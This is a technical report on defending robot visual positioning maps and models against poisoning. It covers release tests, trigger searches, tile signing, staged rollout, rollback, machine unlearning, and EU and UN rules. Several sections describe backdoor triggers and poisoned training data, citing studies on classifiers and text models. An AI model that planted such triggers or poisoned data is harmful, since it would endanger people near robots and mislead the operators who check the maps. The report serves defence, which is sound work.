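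These states call for different responses. A robot in the degraded state still has a rough but usable position estimate. It can slow down or move to the middle of a wide pavement, where it can tolerate a larger error. Slowing down shortens the distance it travels before a warning, though it doesn't improve the estimate. At half a metre per second, the robot travels 2 metres during a four-second delay instead of 9.

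In the fallback state, the robot must discard the visual estimate and switch to another source. Wheel sensors can take over for a short distance. If the last trusted position was accurate to within 0.3 metres, the alert limit is 0.5 metres, and the wheel error stays below 2% of the distance travelled, the robot can travel 10 metres before it must stop. It should measure this distance from a position recorded before the attack could have begun, which may be several seconds before the alarm. GPS can still identify the street, but it isn't accurate enough to show which side of the kerb the robot is on.

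As a last resort, a slow robot on a pavement can stop. If it is in the middle of a crossing, it would be safer to continue to the far side, using lidar or a camera to avoid obstacles without a map. A drone can't just stop, because hovering in place also requires a position estimate, so it may have to land using its height sensor. An aircraft approaching a runway can climb away and try again with other instruments.

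The robot can also ask a remote operator, who can see a kerb or a shop sign through its camera but shouldn't judge its position from a screen that shows the disputed map. The false alarm rate determines whether this is practical. If each of 1,000 robots raised a false alarm every 40 minutes, operators would receive 25 a minute, and at one minute per call, handling them would occupy 25 people full time.

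Cautious responses give an attacker an easier goal. Someone who can't steer a robot into the road may still be able to stop every robot on a street by covering a shopfront. Comparing alarms across the fleet would help the operator find the cause. If several robots raise an alarm at the same corner, the map or the street has probably changed, and the operator can send the others another way. A dirty camera is probably the cause when a single robot raises alarms in many places.

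## Testing, signing and rolling back maps and models

A robot can't detect that the whole map around it has shifted if all its measurements come from that map. The operator can catch such a shift before release by comparing the new map with the old one and with independently measured positions. The release checks below are based on how these maps work and on ordinary practice in surveying and software, not on tests of a deployed VPS.

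### Test images from surveyed points

A surveyed point is a spot whose coordinates a surveyor has measured without using the VPS map. The operator takes photographs from many such points, records the camera's pose for each one, and never uses the photographs to build a map. Before each release, the operator localizes the photographs on both the old map and the new one.

Each place needs its own error limit, because a city-wide average hides a local error. Suppose a city has 1,000 streets with ten test images each, and the typical error is 20 centimetres. If a false scan shifts one street by 2 metres, the average error over all 10,000 images rises from 20 to about 20.2 centimetres, which nobody would notice. The 99th percentile hardly changes either, because the shift affects only 0.1% of the images.

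On the street itself, all ten images move 2 metres in the same direction. The operator can measure this with the average movement

s = (1/n) Σᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ)

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the positions of test image i on the old and new maps, and n is the number of images. If the errors are random and independent, s has a standard error of 20 × √2/√10, or about 9 centimetres, in each direction. A limit of 40 centimetres would catch the shifted street and raise a false alarm somewhere in the city in about 1 release in 60. A limit of 27 centimetres would flag about five sound streets in every release.

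The surveyed coordinates show which map is wrong. If the false scan was already in the old map, removing it also moves the street by 2 metres, so comparing only the two maps would make the correction look like an attack. Checking against the survey also keeps small shifts from adding up over several releases, which can happen when the operator checks each new scan only against the previous one.

The operator also has to count the images that no longer localize. If six of a street's ten images fail to localize on the new map, the other four may still give very accurate positions. Similarly, reprojection error can improve when a reconstruction collapses.

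Tests at surveyed points detect tampering only nearby, so an attacker who knows where the points are can target another street. With little effort, the operator can compare wall positions in the old and new maps across the whole area and send a surveyor wherever they differ. Test images also go out of date, so a test may fail only because a shopfront has changed.

### Finding the conditions in which localization fails

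A map that passes in clear weather can fail in fog, so stress tests worsen the conditions until localization fails. Hefny and colleagues automated this for seven SLAM programs by adding simulated weather, camera damage and video faults to recorded footage. Their software tests both ends of a severity range, then repeatedly tests the midpoint of the interval where the result changes from pass to fail.

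In one search, a daytime drive was altered to look like a foggy night, and an error above 1.5 metres counted as a failure. ORB-SLAM3's error was 0.3 metres when visibility was 24 metres, and 28.3 metres when visibility was 21 metres. The search took 8 trials, compared with the 37 needed to test the range in small steps.

The fog model shows how small that change was. The fraction of a surface's contrast that reaches the camera is

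t = exp(−3.912 d/V)

where d is the distance to the surface and V is the visibility. For a wall 10 metres away, t falls from about 20% to 16% between the two tests. A test at 50 metres' visibility and another at 20 would have shown a pass and a failure without revealing how abrupt the change was.

Combined faults can also do more damage than separate ones. For a program that maps with Gaussian splats, severe rain alone raised the error from 1.1 to 1.4 metres, and a very dirty lens alone raised it to 1.5. Together they raised it to about 3.8 metres.

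These programs built their own maps, none of which was poisoned. A VPS operator could run the same search on the old and new versions of a shared map. If localization on a street used to work in visibility as low as 24 metres and now fails at 60, the new map has probably lost useful landmarks there, even if it passes every clear-weather test. The operator could also vary the share of false matches rather than the fog. The search assumes that a system that works in severe conditions also works in milder ones, which is less certain for poisoning than for fog.

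### Searching a model for hidden triggers

Ordinary accuracy tests are poor at finding backdoors. In *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020) trained three types of network on flower photographs and small everyday images. Poisoned images made up about 2% of the flower training set. The attack succeeded more than 60% of the time with several combinations of network and trigger, yet accuracy was nearly the same on clean validation images as on a set containing poisoned ones.

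An operator therefore has to look for the trigger itself. One way is to paste many patterns into test images from different streets and check whether any pattern sends their estimated positions to the same place. Software can also search for such a pattern by starting with random pixels and adjusting them. If a small patch has this effect on images that have nothing else in common, the model needs further inspection.

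A search for backdoor triggers finds only the kinds it covers. Truong and colleagues used black squares, but also a faint wave across the whole picture, which a search for small patches would miss. A trigger might also work on only one street. A clean result therefore doesn't prove that a model has no backdoor.

### Signing map tiles and model files

Operators usually divide a large map into tiles, files that each cover a small area. They can sign each tile so that devices reject any that are changed after signing. The same method works for model files.

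The signature should also cover the tile's area and version number. Otherwise, an attacker could deliver a genuine tile for the wrong district, or an old one that still contains a known fault. A signed list of the tiles in each release prevents a device from combining neighbouring tiles that don't line up.

Signing a map doesn't show that it is correct. If a false scan gets through the release tests, the operator signs the poisoned tile and every device accepts it. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), a set of cybersecurity rules for road vehicles, lists a similar threat in which someone manipulates software before an intact update process delivers it.

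### Releasing in stages and watching the fleet

A staged release gives the new map to a few devices first. If these are a random 1% of devices, a quiet street with 50 visits a day would average only one visit with the new map every two days. The operator should wait until each street has had a minimum number of visits with the new map before releasing it to more devices.

Suppose localization normally fails on 5% of attempts, and the operator waits for 20 attempts on each of 10,000 streets. If a bad tile makes half of the attempts on one street fail, the city-wide failure rate rises only from 5% to about 5.005%. An alarm that triggers when any street has eight or more failures in 20 attempts would detect the bad tile 87% of the time. It would raise a false alarm on at least one sound street in only about 3% of releases, assuming failures are independent.

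A shifted map may cause no failures, so the operator also has to watch for disagreement with other sensors. The operator can't detect a 2-metre shift from one GPS reading with a 3-metre error, but can detect it by averaging readings from many trips across a fleet. With 100 trips before the release and 100 after it, the change in the average gap between the visual and GPS positions has a standard error of 3 × √2/√100, or about 0.42 metres, so a 2-metre shift stands out clearly. GPS errors caused by reflections from a tall building largely cancel out if the trips take place at similar times of day, because they affect both averages.

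Robots can make an even better comparison by computing their pose on both maps while steering by the old one. This takes more computing, but it measures the shift directly, without the GPS error, and exposes nobody to the new map. The comparison can't detect an error that both maps share.

Reports from the public can be false. Someone with many fake (Sybil) accounts could report failures on a street to make the operator withdraw a good map. Reports from known robots or phones that pass device attestation should therefore carry more weight.

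### Removing a scan from a map

The operator should record which scans supplied each map point, which scans and software version produced each tile, and which tiles helped to place later scans. These records, called data lineage, let the operator trace everything a false scan has affected. Without them, the operator may delete the scan's images but leave its points in the map.

To recover, the operator can first roll the affected tiles back to the last versions it trusts. Devices should refuse old version numbers, so the operator reissues the old content under a new number with a new signature. It then rebuilds the tiles from the original scans, leaving out the false one.

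The rollback is quick but discards genuine updates. If the false scan arrived six months ago, the older tile may lack a shopfront that several honest people have scanned since. The rebuild restores those updates, but it has to recompute the positions of any honest scans that the software positioned with the false one. The operator can do this only if it has kept the scans, and keeping them may conflict with promises to delete contributors' images.

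A tile is easy to rebuild because its inputs are few and local. Rebuilding a tile made from 40 scans of 300 images each requires 12,000 images, however large the rest of the map is. A small neural map of one place is also easy to rebuild, since the operator can train a new one on the remaining scans.

### Why a shared model is harder to repair

A model trained on pooled scans has no separate part for each scan. Training changes the weights θ in many small steps:

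θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(Bₜ; θₜ)

Bₜ is the batch of images used at step t, L measures the model's errors on them, ∇L is the direction in which those errors grow fastest, and η sets the size of the step. Every later step starts from weights that earlier batches have changed, so subtracting one bad batch's step afterwards doesn't undo its influence on the rest of training.

The operator could return to a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved before the first false scan, and repeat the training from there. If the training uses each scan once, in random order, and 100 scans are false, the first false scan comes up on average about 1% of the way through, so the operator has to repeat about 99% of the work. Using the false scans together in a late batch would leave less training to repeat, but the operator doesn't know in advance which scans are false.

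An operator can hold back unconfirmed scans. Removing a bad scan from a shared model takes much more work than removing it from a map tile, so it makes sense to require more confirmation before using a scan for training than before adding it to a local map.

### Fine-tuning and machine unlearning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on other data. Truong and colleagues trained their networks on 76% of the images, some of which were poisoned, then fine-tuned them on a clean 19%. After a few passes through the clean images, the backdoors worked much less often, and accuracy did not suffer. But one type of network still gave the attacker's answer on almost 20% of the images with a black square. That would be a substantial risk for a robot taking ten images a second, although monitoring could reject isolated false positions.

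Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen examples without retraining the model from scratch. A common method reverses the sign in the equation above for the bad examples, so the model gets worse at reproducing them. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) applied this to models that summarise text. Unlearning about 1,000 poisoned examples took 30 to 40 minutes on one graphics card and hardly changed the quality of the summaries.

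That speed is useful only after someone has found the poison. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods rapidly get worse when the operator has identified less than 80% of the manipulated data. If an attacker sent 100 false scans, finding 70 might not be enough. Even retraining from scratch can fail because, as *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) points out, any poison left in the data plants the trigger in the new model too. The method in *Potion* works from a partial list of the poison and reduced the average loss of accuracy to 1.41%, from 5.68% with an earlier method.

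Even a complete list of the poisoned examples doesn't guarantee that unlearning will work. *Position* (2026) describes tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues in which all the examples chosen for removal were poisoned. Across several attacks and model designs, the unlearning methods often failed to remove the harmful behaviour. *MUBox* (2025) found that success varied greatly with the type of attack. In its tests on mislabelled images, one method preserved the model's accuracy when unlearning 2,500 images but not when unlearning 5,000.

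These results come from models that classify images or process text, so it is unknown how well unlearning would repair a positioning model. After any repair, the operator would need to repeat both the trigger search and the accuracy tests. For a robot, the safer choice is to go back to a model trained before the false scans arrived, even if it is less accurate.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act addresses poisoning, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems need measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, model poisoning and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Their instructions must state their accuracy. Systems that keep learning must also limit feedback loops, in which wrong outputs influence later inputs. A VPS could create such a loop if robots tagged new images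 with positions from a wrong map.

The article sets no numerical limits, and standards will have to fill in much of the detail. A company could, for example, report an average accuracy for a whole city without revealing that accuracy is poor on one street. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al.) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and possible difficulties in applying them.

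These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that a company may keep selling a type of system already on the market by the relevant date, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. It is unclear whether a new map or a retrained model would count as a significant change.

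### Delivery robots, cars and drones

Delivery robots probably come under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023). Its definition of machinery doesn't name them, but it covers powered assemblies with moving parts built for a specific purpose. This matters in practice because Coco already operates in Helsinki. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026).

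The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or intentional corruption. Where the risks call for it, control systems must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties. A map that keeps a robot out of the road could well count as critical data. The Omnibus stopped Article 15 from applying directly to machinery. The European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

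UN Regulation 155 already applies to cars. It requires manufacturers to assess risks from suppliers and external systems, monitor vehicles on the road for attacks, and report the results at least once a year. The regulation lists information from an untrusted source as a threat, and suggests comparing data from different sources as a defence against some kinds of manipulation. It doesn't specifically mention map data. Pavement robots probably fall outside its vehicle categories.

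Aviation law governs drones. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain aviation rules about AI safety components. A drone maker's duties will therefore depend on those rules. The Machinery Regulation excludes machines specially designed for military or police use.

In 2025, NIST, the US standards agency, published voluntary guidance that classifies attacks on machine learning. It distinguishes poisoning from evasion, in which an attacker alters the input to a finished model, and from attacks that extract private information. An operator can use it as a checklist, but would have to add entries for physical changes to a street and for scans with false coordinates.

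| Rule | Delivery robot | Car | Separate map supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Not directly; similar duties due by August 2028 | Not directly; vehicle law takes the lead | Only if its own system is high-risk |
| Machinery Regulation | Probably, from January 2027 | No, if vehicle approval law covers it | Mostly through contracts, unless it sells a safety component |
| UN Regulation 155 | Probably not | Yes, through the manufacturer | Through contracts |
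| NIST taxonomy | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |

### Who answers for a poisoned map

The map supplier has the scans and can test them, but most of these duties fall on the vehicle or robot maker. The UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* says only vehicle manufacturers can get approval under UN Regulation 155. Manufacturers have to pass security requirements on to their suppliers.

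The supplier's legal position depends partly on whether its service is a safety component. Under the Omnibus, a component qualifies if it is meant to reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure endangers them. A supplier could argue that its service only helps a robot find addresses, while the robot's obstacle sensors keep people safe. But if those sensors don't recognise the edge of a road, a 2-metre positioning error could put the robot in traffic. The Machinery Regulation's definition is narrower, because it covers only components that are sold separately and that the machine doesn't need to function.

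Suppose a member of the public uploads a false scan to an open collection, a VPS company imports it, and a robot in Helsinki drives into the road. The robot's manufacturer had to protect critical data but may never have seen the map, because the VPS server returned only a pose. A third company may run the robot. These rules don't clearly divide responsibility among the companies, so contracts will have to assign much of it. A robot maker could require the VPS company to limit how far any street may shift in one release, report suspected poisoning promptly, send a map version number with every pose, and roll back a bad tile by a set deadline.
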